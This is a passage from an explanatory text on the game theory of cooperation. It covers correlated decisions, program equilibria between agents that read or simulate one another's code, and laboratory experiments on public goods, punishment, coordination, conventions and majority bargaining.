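In the square-root case, halving the probability from 50 to 25 per cent removes most of the gain. Each type expects less help because there seem to be fewer agents of the other type, and those agents give 10 per cent of their resources instead of half. Stuart Armstrong had earlier called this a "double decrease". With logarithmic payoffs, even a small share of a billion units is worth a lot to the recipient, so compromise remains valuable at lower probabilities.

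These figures assume that all agents have the same prior probabilities and choose the same bargaining solution. Treutlein considers the first assumption unrealistic for people, and does not estimate how much of the gain agents would lose if they chose different solutions.

### Whether the correlation is more than a belief

In Treutlein's model, the correlations between agents' choices are subjective probabilities. He leaves open how an agent could establish that another agent's decision depends on the same reasoning as its own, or which agents it should count as similar. One objection is that a player could then justify almost any choice by adopting suitable beliefs.

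Such a belief can be fragile. Suppose a player in the public goods example has no idea how many people contribute, considers every proportion equally likely, and treats their own choice as typical. The probability that any other player contributes is then two thirds if this player contributes and one third if they don't. D is 0.33, which is enough to favour contributing. But if the player first learns what one previous participant chose, D falls to 0.25, just below the threshold, whatever that choice was. After twenty choices split like those of Hofstadter's friends, D is only 0.04. The correlation arises because the player doesn't know how people generally behave, so it weakens as they find out.

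One reply is that beliefs about other players are subjective in ordinary game theory too, and can still have good evidence behind them. Aumann interpreted a player's random choice as the others' uncertainty about what that player will do. A better reply is that a player who has followed Hofstadter's argument should consider others who have followed it, not people in general. Their choices may be much more closely related to the player's own, but the ten-player game needs at least three such people besides the player. In a vast universe there may be plenty, and Treutlein finds that doubts about how others reason do not in themselves remove the gains from cooperation. The gains do shrink if agents expect those with different values to be less likely to reason as they do. Since the agents never meet, they cannot check how the others reason.

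The case for correlation between agents' choices is strongest for copies of a known program, because anyone can run the program twice and compare the results. Correlation between people's choices is still largely a guess.

### Programs that read one another

Artificial agents may be able to read each other's code instead of guessing what the others will do. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other players' source code and then chooses an action. Suppose all ten players in the public goods example submit the program "contribute if the other nine programs are identical to this one, and otherwise keep the unit". Everyone gets 3. A player who submits anything else causes the other nine programs to keep their units and gets at most 1. The programs are therefore in equilibrium, even though the game is played only once. Because the choice of program affects what the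 other programs do, even a causal decision theorist would submit this one.

Moshe Tennenholtz called such an outcome a program equilibrium in 2004 and proved a folk theorem for it. The theorem covers much the same payoffs as the folk theorem for repeated games, as long as players choosing independently can produce them, but the players don't need to be patient or play more than once.

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof compare one another's text. If one of the ten programmers renames a variable, all ten programs keep their units, even though they would otherwise behave identically. A program that tolerates such differences might contribute if it can prove that the others will. But Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be difficult or impossible.

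Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that programs should run one another instead. In a two-player dilemma, his program contributes unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its choice. If both players submit this program, each simulation may start another, but the chain is certain to end. When ε is 0.05, it ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program in the chain contributes, so all the others do too. With the same ε, the program contributes only 5 per cent of the time against one that always keeps the unit. It treats programs that behave the same way alike, even if their code differs.

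### Simulation with three or more players

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts two new runs, each of which may start two more. If ε is 0.05, the process has about a 5 per cent chance of finishing. It is certain to finish only if ε is at least one half with three players, or at least 8/9 with ten. At 8/9, the ten programs would contribute unconditionally so often that a defector would lose at most 11 per cent of the others' contributions, less than the 26 per cent needed to deter defection.

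In some games, simulating one of the others at random is enough. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player public goods dilemma, and the same algebra applies to the ten-player example. If one player's program always keeps the unit, each of the other nine keeps it with probability

(1 − ε) / (1 + 8ε).

This probability has the same role as D, but it follows from the code rather than from opinion. It is at least 0.26 when ε is at most 0.24. When ε is 0.05, it is 0.68, so a single program that never contributes will stop most contributions by the others. That is enough to deter a rational defector, but the group also loses those contributions if someone submits such a program by mistake.

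The method fails when players must punish a particular player. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each give 3 to everybody or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. Defecting gains a player 5, so deterring it requires both a loss of 3 from the other's retaliation and a loss of 3 imposed by player 1. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected first, or may be retaliating against player 3 in a simulation further down the chain. If player 1 punishes the wrong player, the 3 goes to the one who defected first.

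Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program reads the sequence until it finds a number below ε. The program's position in an imaginary repeated game is the count of numbers that came before that one. At position 0, it acts as it would in the first round. At any later position, it simulates every program at each earlier position by passing them the sequence with one or more numbers removed from the start. Each simulation starts from an earlier position than the program that runs it, so the process must end. The simulations also give the program a full history of every program's earlier actions, including which program defected first.

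The result behaves like a repeated game with a discount factor of 1 − ε, so the programmers choose how patient the players are. The trigger strategy works in the public goods example if 1 − ε is at least 0.26, so ε can now be as high as 0.74. Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain the same range of payoffs that the folk theorem gives for repeated games. Ten programs have only ten distinct runs at each position, so a program that stores the results needs about 190 runs on average when ε is 0.05. If programs repeated one another's work instead, the number of simulations would still grow explosively.

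If each program has only its own random numbers, the theorem still holds for games in which every player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as the linear public goods game. In other games, players may fail to coordinate a punishment. Cooper and colleagues imagine three pirates who can share 30 gold pieces equally. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. A pirate can defect only part of the time, so that the other two detect it independently. Often only one of them will then hire a lawyer, which achieves nothing. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, no programs that depend on simulating one another can guarantee full cooperation in this game, provided they cannot use failure to halt as a threat.

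They suggest that program games could describe smart contracts, institutions with transparent rules, or language models that act on prompts written by different people. In each case, players must act through the code they disclose. The shared-randomness method also requires that others can run that code with random numbers they supply. Even then, it is also an equilibrium for all ten programs to always keep the unit, so no player gains by switching alone to a more cooperative program.

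## Laboratory experiments: free riding in groups of people

Theory does not settle how much people will cooperate, so economists pay volunteers to play the games. The experimenters can set m, N and the number of rounds and change one at a time, which they could not do in a real fishery.

### Partial contributions that decline

In a typical public goods experiment, four people who cannot talk to one another each receive 20 tokens per round and can put any number of them into a common fund. The marginal return is 0.4, so each would have 32 tokens instead of 20 if everyone gave everything. The group usually plays ten rounds, and the players know in advance which round is last.

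First-round contributions tend to average between 40 and 60 per cent of the tokens. They then fall, and by the last round most players give little or nothing. Behaviour therefore starts far from the predicted universal defection and comes close to it by the end.

In "Are People Conditionally Cooperative?" (2001), Urs Fischbacher, Simon Gächter and Ernst Fehr asked 44 students how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. These answers determined the contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, so careless answers could cost money. Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 per cent were free riders, who gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Another 14 per cent gave more as the others' average rose to about half of their tokens, and less after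 that. The rest followed no clear pattern.

A mix of conditional cooperators and free riders is enough to cause the decline. Suppose that players in the ten-player example can contribute part of their unit. Three of them never contribute, and each of the other seven contributes whatever the rest of the group averaged in the previous round. If those seven start at 0.6, they give 0.4 in the second round, 0.27 in the third and 0.12 by the fifth, although none of them has become less willing to cooperate. Real contributions fall more slowly. Most conditional cooperators in the experiment also gave somewhat less than the others' average, which would cause a decline even without free riders.

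Another explanation is that players take a few rounds to learn that they earn more by free riding. James Andreoni tested this in "Why Free Ride?" (1988) by unexpectedly restarting the game after the last round. Contributions rose again, which should not have happened if players had just learned to keep their tokens. But confusion probably accounts for some of the cooperation. In "Conditional Cooperation and Confusion in Public-Goods Experiments" (2016), Maxwell Burton-Chellew, Claire El Mouden and Stuart West had people play with computers, so that no other person could benefit from a contribution. Many still gave more when the computers gave more, and these players were more likely to misunderstand the game. The figure of one half therefore probably overstates how many people match others' contributions out of fairness.

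### Group size in the public goods game

Olson expected large groups to fail, and the first experiments by Isaac and Walker supported him only when m fell as the group grew. Isaac and colleagues then extended the comparison to groups of 40 and 100. According to *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, these larger groups provided the good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10 when m was 0.3. When m was 0.75, group size made no significant difference.

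Simple self-interest cannot explain this, because when m is 0.3 a contributor loses 0.7 of each unit contributed, whatever the group size. But if everyone contributes one unit, each player receives 1.2 in a group of four and 30 in a group of a hundred, so people who care at all about the group's total have a much better reason to contribute in the larger group.

Daniele Nosenzo, Simone Quercia and Martin Sefton found in "Cooperation in Small Groups" (2015) that the effect of group size on contributions depended on m. With m at 0.3, groups of eight contributed more than groups of four. With m at 0.75, they contributed less, and pairs contributed the most. According to Duffy and Xie's summary, larger groups find cooperation harder to sustain, but the larger social benefit can outweigh this when m is low.

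Groups of different sizes can also be compared without holding m constant. Duffy and Xie describe later work that compares them by the distance between m and 1/N, the return above which full contribution becomes worthwhile for the group. In the ten-player example this distance is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. To match it, a group of four would need an m of 0.45 and a group of a hundred an m of 0.21. Small and large groups behaved similarly when the distance was the same. In groups of 60 and 100, people contributed even when m was 0.04 or less and any one contribution had an almost negligible effect.

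These results count against Olson's claim in its general form. However, the games had few rounds, and contributing part of one's tokens is easier than sustaining full cooperation.

### Uncertainty about the other players

When a game has a known last round, self-interested players have no reason to cooperate in that round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start. Experimenters can remove this problem by ending the game at random. Full cooperation can then be an equilibrium, but so can universal defection. Players don't know which to expect, a doubt economists call strategic uncertainty.

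They measure it with the basin of attraction for always defecting. Suppose each player chooses either the trigger strategy or always defecting. The basin is the range of beliefs about the others for which always defecting earns more. If a player in a pair must be at least 33 per cent sure that the other will use the trigger strategy for it to be the better choice, the basin runs from 0 to 0.33, so its size is 0.33. A larger basin makes cooperation riskier.

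In 2018, Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette compared many two-player experiments and found that this measure predicted cooperation well. People seldom cooperated when the basin was larger than one half, and below that point they cooperated more as it shrank.

With more players, a cooperator has to rely on all the others. In the public goods example, the trigger strategy costs 0.7 in the first round. From the next round on it gains 2 per round, but only if the other nine players use it too. If each of them does so independently with probability p, the strategy is worth trying when

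p^(N−1) × δ/(1 − δ) × (mN − 1) ≥ 1 − m.

With δ at 0.9, this condition becomes 18 × p⁹ ≥ 0.7, so p must be at least 0.70. The table gives the required p for other group sizes.

| Players | Required p, m fixed at 0.3 | Required p, m × N fixed at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

With m fixed, players in a group of a hundred need far less patience to sustain cooperation than players in a group of four, but each needs much more confidence in each of the others. A theory based only on patience would not account for this need for confidence.

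The calculation changes if players expect the others to act alike, as Hofstadter thought they should. If all the others will either cooperate or defect together, a player in a group of any size needs only as much confidence as with a single partner.

### Testing the measure

In *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment to distinguish between these two possibilities. Each player received $20 if the whole group cooperated and $11 if everyone defected. Cooperating cost a player either $9 or $1, whatever the others did, and it benefited the others only if all of them cooperated as well. After each round, players learned only whether everyone else had cooperated, and the game continued with probability 0.75. Each participant played 20 games with changing partners.

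The cost and the group size were chosen to offset each other. If each player treats the others' choices as independent, four players with a cost of $1 face the same basin as two players with a cost of $9. The table shows behaviour in the last five games, when participants had experience, alongside the cooperation predicted from the two-player experiments.

| Players | Cost | Basin size | Cooperation, first round | Cooperation, later rounds | Predicted, later rounds |
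|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 50% | 45% | 37% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.69 | 4% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.33 | 79% | 41% | 37% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.69 | 36% | 19% | 16% |

The prediction for later rounds was close in every case except groups of four with the higher cost, where cooperation almost disappeared. It was less accurate for the first round, when players facing the same basin size were much more willing to cooperate if it cost only $1. Boczoń and colleagues also estimated how far players treated the others as a single bloc. The model that best fitted later rounds gave this possibility a weight of only 3 per cent, so people did not behave as if everyone in the group would make the same choice.

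The average rates overstate how much the larger groups achieved. In the last five games, no group of ten ever cooperated fully. Nearly a fifth of the choices after the first round were cooperative, but each cost the player who made it $1 and benefited nobody.

Previous experience with a different group size had little lasting effect. When participants moved from groups of four to pairs halfway through a session, first-round cooperation rose from 18 to 60 per cent. When others moved from pairs to groups of four, cooperation stayed high at first, then fell to 17 per cent by the end.

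In another version, only two of the four players had to cooperate for the group to succeed. That is the same number as in a pair, but each of the four would rather leave the cooperating to somebody else. Groups succeeded in 26 per cent of rounds, compared with 36 per cent for pairs. The measure correctly predicted this lower success rate. It did not predict that these groups would do better than groups in which all four had to cooperate, which never succeeded, because it implied that always defecting was the better choice whatever a player believed about the others.

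If doubt about the others is the main obstacle, talking should help. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four chat before each game with the $9 cost. Nearly everyone cooperated in the first round, and cooperation in later rounds was about 80 per cent. When the chance of another round was only one half, which made the trigger strategy barely an equilibrium, chatting raised first-round cooperation to 30 per cent, but later cooperation was only 4 per cent. Talking helped groups reach cooperation when it was already in their interest, but did not replace the incentive to maintain it.

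### The same incentives at every group size

A group-size effect is hard to interpret if larger groups also need more patience. To avoid this problem, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, kept the payoffs from universal cooperation, universal defection, cooperating alone and defecting alone constant across groups of two, three, four, six and nine, so the trigger strategy required the same discount factor at every size. In intermediate cases, a player's payoff depended on the fraction of the others who cooperated. Participants could change their choice at any moment, and each game lasted a minute on average.

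Cooperation fell steadily with group size, from 57 per cent in pairs to 13 per cent in groups of nine. Full cooperation fell more abruptly. Pairs and groups of three often achieved it and got better at it over the 21 games, while groups of four or more rarely achieved it and did not improve. Experiments with simulated markets had already found a boundary at a similar size. Martínez-Martínez and Normann recall the phrase "two are few and four are many", which Steffen Huck and colleagues used to sum up their results in 2004.

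The basin measure predicted the direction of the effect but not the point at which cooperation would collapse. For one set of payoffs, the basin grew from 0.002 in pairs to 0.12 in groups of four and 0.45 in groups of nine. The two-player experiments suggest that cooperation should be possible when the basin is below one half, as it was in all three cases, and cooperation should have been common at 0.12.

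One possible reason is that the calculation treats each tenth of a second as a round, so it assumes that a cooperator who meets a defector loses only a tenth of a second's payoff before switching. If people take five seconds to notice and respond, the basin rises to about 0.45 for groups of four and 0.74 for groups of nine, which is closer to what happened. How well the measure predicts cooperation therefore depends on how quickly players react, which the payoffs alone don't determine.

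Martínez-Martínez and Normann also let some participants choose intermediate levels of cooperation with a slider. Cooperation was much lower with the slider, even in pairs, although players could start with a small contribution and raise it as others responded. This was because too few players were willing to raise their contributions first.

### Replacing people with predictable partners

Duffy and Xie removed strategic uncertainty. Each participant played in a population of twelve with eleven computer programs, or robots. The participants knew that the robots followed the contagious strategy, defecting permanently once they had met a defector. The computer randomly regrouped the twelve every round.

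The larger groups now cooperated more. With a temptation of 0.5 and a 75 per cent chance of another round, participants cooperated 80 per cent of the time in groups of six and 36 per cent in pairs. This matches the theory, since at this temptation players benefit from cooperating in groups of six but not in pairs. With a temptation of 0.3, low enough for players in pairs to benefit from cooperating, pairs cooperated 69 per cent of the time.

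Duffy and Xie then put some of the people back. In groups of six with the same payoffs, the results were as follows.

| People in the population of twelve | Robots | Cooperation by the people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 80% |
| 2 | 10 | 42% |
| 6 | 6 | 6% and 10% in two sessions |

Cooperation was still an equilibrium in all three cases. The participants with eleven robots could work out when cooperating would benefit them, so poor calculation can't explain the collapse. One other person whose behaviour participants could not predict was enough to halve cooperation. This is stronger evidence about the cause than a comparison of group sizes, because the payoffs, the group size and the strategy of the remaining robots stayed the same.

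### Punishment

In "Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments" (2000), Fehr and Gächter gave players a way to punish free riders without hurting the other contributors. After each round, the four players saw what each of the others had contributed and could pay to reduce anyone else's earnings. Contributions no longer declined, and in groups that stayed together they rose close to the maximum.

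Members of a lasting group may punish because they expect to benefit from better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter's "Altruistic Punishment in Humans" (2002) ruled this out by never grouping the same two people twice. Punishers spent one token for every three they took from the recipient, and gained nothing by it. Still, 84 per cent of the 240 participants punished somebody at least once, and most punishment was by above-average contributors against below-average ones. In the last round with punishment, more than three quarters of participants contributed at least 15 of their 20 tokens, whereas in the last round without it, about three fifths contributed nothing.

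These results are evidence against the assumption that players care only about their own payoffs. Punishing is itself a contribution to a public good, because the punisher pays for it while everyone who later meets the reformed free rider benefits. Purely self-interested strangers would each leave the punishing to others.

Punishment costs both the punisher and the punished money, so it does not always make a group better off. Gächter, Elke Renner and Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds in "The Long-Run Benefits of Punishment" (2008). In the short games, the costs cancelled out the gains from higher contributions. In the long games, groups that could punish earned more than those that could not, because the threat alone soon kept contributions high and players seldom had to punish. Ten-round experiments can therefore make punishment look less useful than it would be in a lasting group.

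A more serious problem is that players may punish the wrong people. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment in 16 cities for "Antisocial Punishment Across Societies" (2008). Participants in cities such as Boston and Copenhagen punished mainly free riders, but those in others, including Athens and Muscat, also often punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. Some free riders may have been taking revenge for earlier punishment. When punishment was allowed, average contributions ranged from 5.7 of 20 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

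Antisocial punishment was more common where the rule of law was weaker and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and similar behaviour. With only 16 cities, it is hard to tell which of these differences, if either, is a cause. But the experiment shows that the power to punish does not raise contributions everywhere, because its effect depends on whom the members think it is right to punish.

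The effect of punishment in larger groups again depends on m. Duffy and Xie report that, in a comparison of groups of 4 and 40, punishment was effective in the larger groups when m was the same for both sizes, but not when m was lowered to keep m times N the same. In the second case, each free rider does less harm to any one member, but punishing a free rider costs just as much.

### Avoiding a shared loss

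Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk dilemma in "The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change" (2008). Each member of a group of six started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The target was €120, or €20 each if split equally. If the group reached it, everyone kept the money they had left. If not, they all faced a known chance of losing it.

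Ten groups played at each level of risk.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Average kept if nobody pays | Kept if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At 10 per cent risk, missing the target was the sensible outcome, and at 50 per cent, paying an equal share was worth no more on average than paying nothing. At 90 per cent, half the groups failed, which is harder to explain. Each player would have ended up with €16 more on average if everyone paid an equal share than if everyone paid nothing, and nobody could gain by paying less if the others paid exactly €20 each. With only ten groups, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 per cent.

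Many of the groups that failed at the highest risk came close to the €120 target, so their members paid most of the cost and still faced the loss. When some players contributed too little early on, the others had to make up the difference or let their own earlier payments go to waste.

### Stakes, time and rules

The participants in these experiments had little at stake. Those in Boczoń and colleagues' study earned an average of about $19 for a session of up to 90 minutes, and Isaac and colleagues rewarded some of their groups of forty with extra course credit instead of cash. People might cooperate less if a month's income depended on the outcome, or more if failure would ruin them.

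The games were also short. With a continuation probability of 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average, and even the 50-round punishment games finished in one sitting. Members of a real group can spend years learning whom to trust, and can recruit new members or leave. Most participants were students who had never knowingly met their partners and would not knowingly meet them again.

Most importantly, the experimenters set the rules, including how many people were in each group, what the members could see, and whether they could talk or punish. These choices can matter more than group size. Allowing groups of four to chat raised their cooperation from almost nothing to about 80 per cent, far more than reducing the group to a pair did. A cooperation rate of 41 per cent in one four-player game is therefore a poor estimate of how often four firms or four states will cooperate. The difference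 between two versions of the same game is better evidence, because it isolates the effect of a single change. Groups outside the laboratory must often agree on such rules themselves and bear the burden of enforcing them, which can be another dilemma of the same kind.

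## Laboratory experiments: how groups of people coordinate and bargain

A group that makes its own rules must choose one set from many that would work, and its members seldom rank them the same way. Experimenters study these two difficulties separately. In a pure coordination game, players gain only by matching one another, so free riding cannot explain a failure to coordinate. In a bargaining experiment, players can make binding agreements but must decide how to divide the gains.

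### Schelling's questions and a controlled test

Schelling based his account of focal points partly on informal questionnaires. Of 42 people who tried to match a partner's choice of heads or tails, 36 chose heads. In another problem, three players held the letters A, B and C. Each wrote the three letters in some order, and if all three lists agreed, the player whose letter came first would get $3, the next $2 and the last $1. Alphabetical order is worst for the player with C, yet 14 of the 16 people in that position wrote it, as did 10 of 12 with B and 9 of 12 with A. At those rates, three strangers would all write it 55 per cent of the time, whereas lists in random order would agree less than 3 per cent of the time.

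Many of the people who chose Grand Central Station as a meeting place were Yale students. In *Thomas Schelling*, an interview by Steelman (2005), Schelling explained that most students in New England then attended single-sex colleges. Couples often met in New York, where their trains came into Grand Central. Later students almost never gave that answer. The puzzle first occurred to him on a drive across the country, when he and two friends each worked out where they would go if they lost one another in a strange city. All three chose the main post office because they were already collecting their mail there.

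Schelling had no comparison group, so some people might have named Grand Central because it came to mind first. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, tested this by giving the same questions to two groups of students. One group could answer however they liked, while members of the other tried to match an unknown partner. When asked to name a boy, 9 per cent of the first group wrote John, compared with 50 per cent of the second. Blue was the most common colour among students who answered freely, but most of those trying to match chose red. The students trying to match were therefore looking for an answer that others would look for, even when it differed from the one people usually gave.

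The coordination index measures this kind of agreement as the chance that two different people drawn at random gave the same answer. If ten people split 6, 3 and 1 among three answers, 36 of the 90 ordered pairs of people match (6 × 5 + 3 × 2), so the index is 0.4. The chance that three people drawn at random all agree is 0.175.

### How people find the salient option

Level-k reasoning and team reasoning can predict different choices, as in the example of the three cities and the village. Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, compared the two accounts by telling some participants to pick any option (pickers), others to guess what a picker had chosen (guessers), and others to try to choose the same option as each other (coordinators). Coordinators and guessers should favour the same options if people use level-k reasoning, but coordinators may settle on an option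 that few pickers choose if people reason as a team.

The experiment in Amsterdam strongly supported team reasoning, while the one in Nottingham supported the level-k account. Aharon and colleagues later gave the same questions to language models, and also used a model to classify the human answers by what made them stand out. When told to coordinate, people in Amsterdam moved towards options that lacked some feature the others shared, while people in Nottingham rarely chose them. Bardsley and colleagues concluded that the way people reason depends on the context, which fits the evidence but makes it hard to predict how people will approach a new problem.

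Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, identified some of the conditions that affect whether people use team reasoning. Suppose that two options look alike and pay each player 10 if both choose the same one, while a third pays each player 9 if both choose it. Players who choose at random between the first two match half the time and average 5, so a team reasoner takes the third. They found that people were less likely to use team reasoning when each of the other options would pay both players more, as in this example, and more likely to use it when the best option for the group also gave the most equal payoffs.

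### When players prefer different matches

Focal points are less reliable when players disagree even slightly about which match is best. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) had pairs choose between X and Y. When a match paid each player $5, about three quarters chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64 per cent of the time. In another version, a match paid one player $5 and the other $5.10, and the letter they matched on determined who got more. The chance of a match fell to 38 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected if both had chosen by coin toss.

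When the payoffs differed by ten cents, most people chose the letter that would pay their partner more. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most chose the letter that would pay themselves more. In both cases, the two players tended to choose different letters. The authors attribute the pattern to level-k reasoning.

In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that people coordinated on the salient option more often as the stakes rose if a match paid both players the same, but that the stakes made no difference if the payoffs were unequal.

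A later experiment suggests that the loss depends on the kind of cue. In "Focal Points in Tacit Bargaining Problems" (2013), Andrea Isoni, Anders Poulsen, Robert Sugden and Kei Tsutsui had pairs claim discs on a table without communicating, and both players got nothing if they claimed the same disc. The position of the discs helped them coordinate even when one player would end up with more. Unlike the letter X, position suggests who should have what ("take the ones nearest to you"). Alphabetical order in Schelling's three-player problem also assigned each player a place, although his respondents had no money at stake.

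### Weakest-link groups

A group can also fail to coordinate when everyone agrees on the best outcome. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil showed this in "Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure" (1990), using a weakest-link game. Each player chooses an effort level from 1 to 7. With the payoffs in a later version by Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, each player gets

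$0.20 + $0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − $0.10 × (own choice).

If everyone chooses 7, each player gets $0.90, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets $0.30. A player who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 loses $0.30. Any choice that all players share is a Nash equilibrium, because each level higher costs a player $0.10 and gains nothing, while each level lower saves $0.10 but loses $0.20.

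As in the stag hunt, a player in a larger group needs more confidence in each of the others. If the others will choose either 7 or 1, choosing 7 is worthwhile for a player with one partner who is at least 50 per cent sure that the partner will choose 7. With fourteen others who decide independently, the player needs to be about 95 per cent sure of each.

In every round after the third, at least one member of each of the seven original large groups (14 to 16 people) chose 1. Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached 7. Weber combined these results with those of similar experiments and reported the lowest choice in each group's fifth round.

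| Players | Number of groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14 to 16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

These groups failed even though most of their members were willing to try. In the first round of the original experiment, only 2 of the 107 people in large groups chose 1, while 33 chose 7. But 28 per cent chose 4 or lower. If people choose independently at that rate, the chance that at least one of them chooses 4 or lower is 48 per cent in a pair and over 99 per cent in a group of fifteen. A large group therefore nearly always starts with a low minimum, even if its members are no more cautious than people in pairs. Those who chose higher numbers then lose money and lower their effort. Weber reports that once the minimum in large groups had fallen to the lowest level, they could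 not raise it again.

### Growing a group

Weber pointed out that firms and communities usually start small, and tested whether a group that began as a pair could keep its high effort as it grew. Each session had twelve students, and in five control sessions all of them played from the start. In the others, two people played for several rounds before the rest began joining on a schedule that everyone knew in advance, with all twelve playing in the last few of the 22 rounds. In some of these sessions, the newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every previous round, and everyone knew that they had. In the rest, the newcomers waited in another room and knew nothing of the group's history.

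No control group kept its minimum above 1, and neither did any group whose newcomers were uninformed, so slow growth alone was not enough. Several groups with informed newcomers did better, and in some, everyone still chose 7 once all twelve were playing.

In Weber's explanation, a pair is more likely than a larger group to have a high minimum in the first round. Newcomers who see that record have a reason to choose a high number, and existing members have a reason to expect that they will. A newcomer who hasn't seen it might choose anything, so existing members have a reason to lower their own numbers before the newcomer has chosen. In his model, groups also do better on average if they grow more slowly and add fewer people at a time.

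The method requires existing members to have a success they can show newcomers. It also worked only some of the time, in a game where nobody could gain by exploiting the newcomers' trust.

### Conventions without a centre

In the weakest-link game, one person can spoil the result for everybody. In many other situations, people meet in pairs, and agreement across the whole population is a by-product of those meetings. Researchers use the naming game to study how this happens. The computer scientist Luc Steels developed it in the 1990s to explain how artificial agents could arrive at a shared vocabulary.

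In a common version of the naming game, two members of a population meet and one says a name for an object. If the hearer does not know the name, the hearer remembers it. If the hearer does know it, both forget every other name they had for the object. Suppose Ann knows only "blick" and Ben knows only "toma". If Ann speaks, Ben remembers both names. If Ben next says "blick" to somebody who also knows it, they both forget their other names. Each success makes a name slightly more common, and therefore more likely to succeed the next time. In simulations where anybody can meet anybody, everybody eventually uses the same name. The number of meetings needed grows roughly as the population size to the power of 1.5, so a population a hundred times larger needs about ten times as many meetings per member.

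Damon Centola and Andrea Baronchelli tested the idea on people in "The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions" (2015). In each round, players in an online population of 24 to 96 people were paired, and both partners saw a picture of a face and typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not, and then saw what the other had typed. Players did not know how large the population was and had no incentive to agree on a name that everyone shared.

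A single name took over when players could meet anyone in the population. When they met only a few fixed neighbours, several names survived in different parts of the network, and players could match their neighbours without the whole population agreeing. The incentives in each meeting were the same, so the pattern of contacts determined whether a group-wide convention formed. The experiment tests only the easier kind of group coordination, in which matching most of one's partners is enough.

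### Overturning a convention

Once a convention exists, no one gains by abandoning it alone. In "Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention" (2018), Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Baronchelli asked how many people it takes to change one. They let ten online groups of 20 to 30 people settle on a name, then introduced confederates who used a different name in every meeting. When confederates made up about a quarter of the group or more, they won over most of the others. Smaller minorities had little lasting effect, and in one comparison a minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than a minority that failed.

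A minority can change which name a group uses because people judge what is normal from a limited number of encounters. Suppose each person uses whichever name they have met more often in their last twelve encounters, and everyone outside the minority still uses the old name. If the minority is 15 per cent of the group, each person has a 0.07 per cent chance of having met the new name more often. At 25 per cent, the chance is 1.4 per cent, about twenty times as high. Each person who switches makes others more likely to switch, but if people switch too slowly, they may meet the old name again and return to it before enough others follow. If people remember more encounters, chance matters less and the minority has to be larger.

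The 25 per cent figure therefore does not hold in general. The participants had no reason to prefer one name to another, and the confederates never gave in, however often they failed to match. People who lose money with every mismatch might give up sooner. In "Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments" (2021), James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler found that groups often kept a convention after most members would have preferred another, because nobody wanted to bear the cost of changing first.

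### Bargaining by majority vote

Players who can make proposals and vote on them don't need to rely on salience or precedent. Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Steven Lehrer studied such groups in "Bargaining in Legislatures" (2003), an experiment based on Baron and Ferejohn's model. Five people divided $25 by majority vote. A randomly chosen member proposed a division. If the proposal failed, the money shrank by 20 per cent and the group tried again with a new proposer.

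Under a closed rule, the group votes on each proposal without amending it. The model predicts that the proposer will keep 68 per cent (1 − 0.8 × 4/10), or $17, pay $4 to each of two others and leave the last two with nothing. It also predicts that the proposal will pass immediately.

The prediction about coalition size became more accurate as participants gained experience. Early proposals often gave everybody something, but groups moved towards coalitions of three that left the other two members out. Proposers took more than their partners, as the model predicts, but the difference was much smaller than the predicted $17 to $4. Under an open rule, where another member could offer an amendment before the vote, groups took longer to agree and divided the money more equally. Coalitions of three were much less common than under the closed rule, although the model predicted them in both cases.

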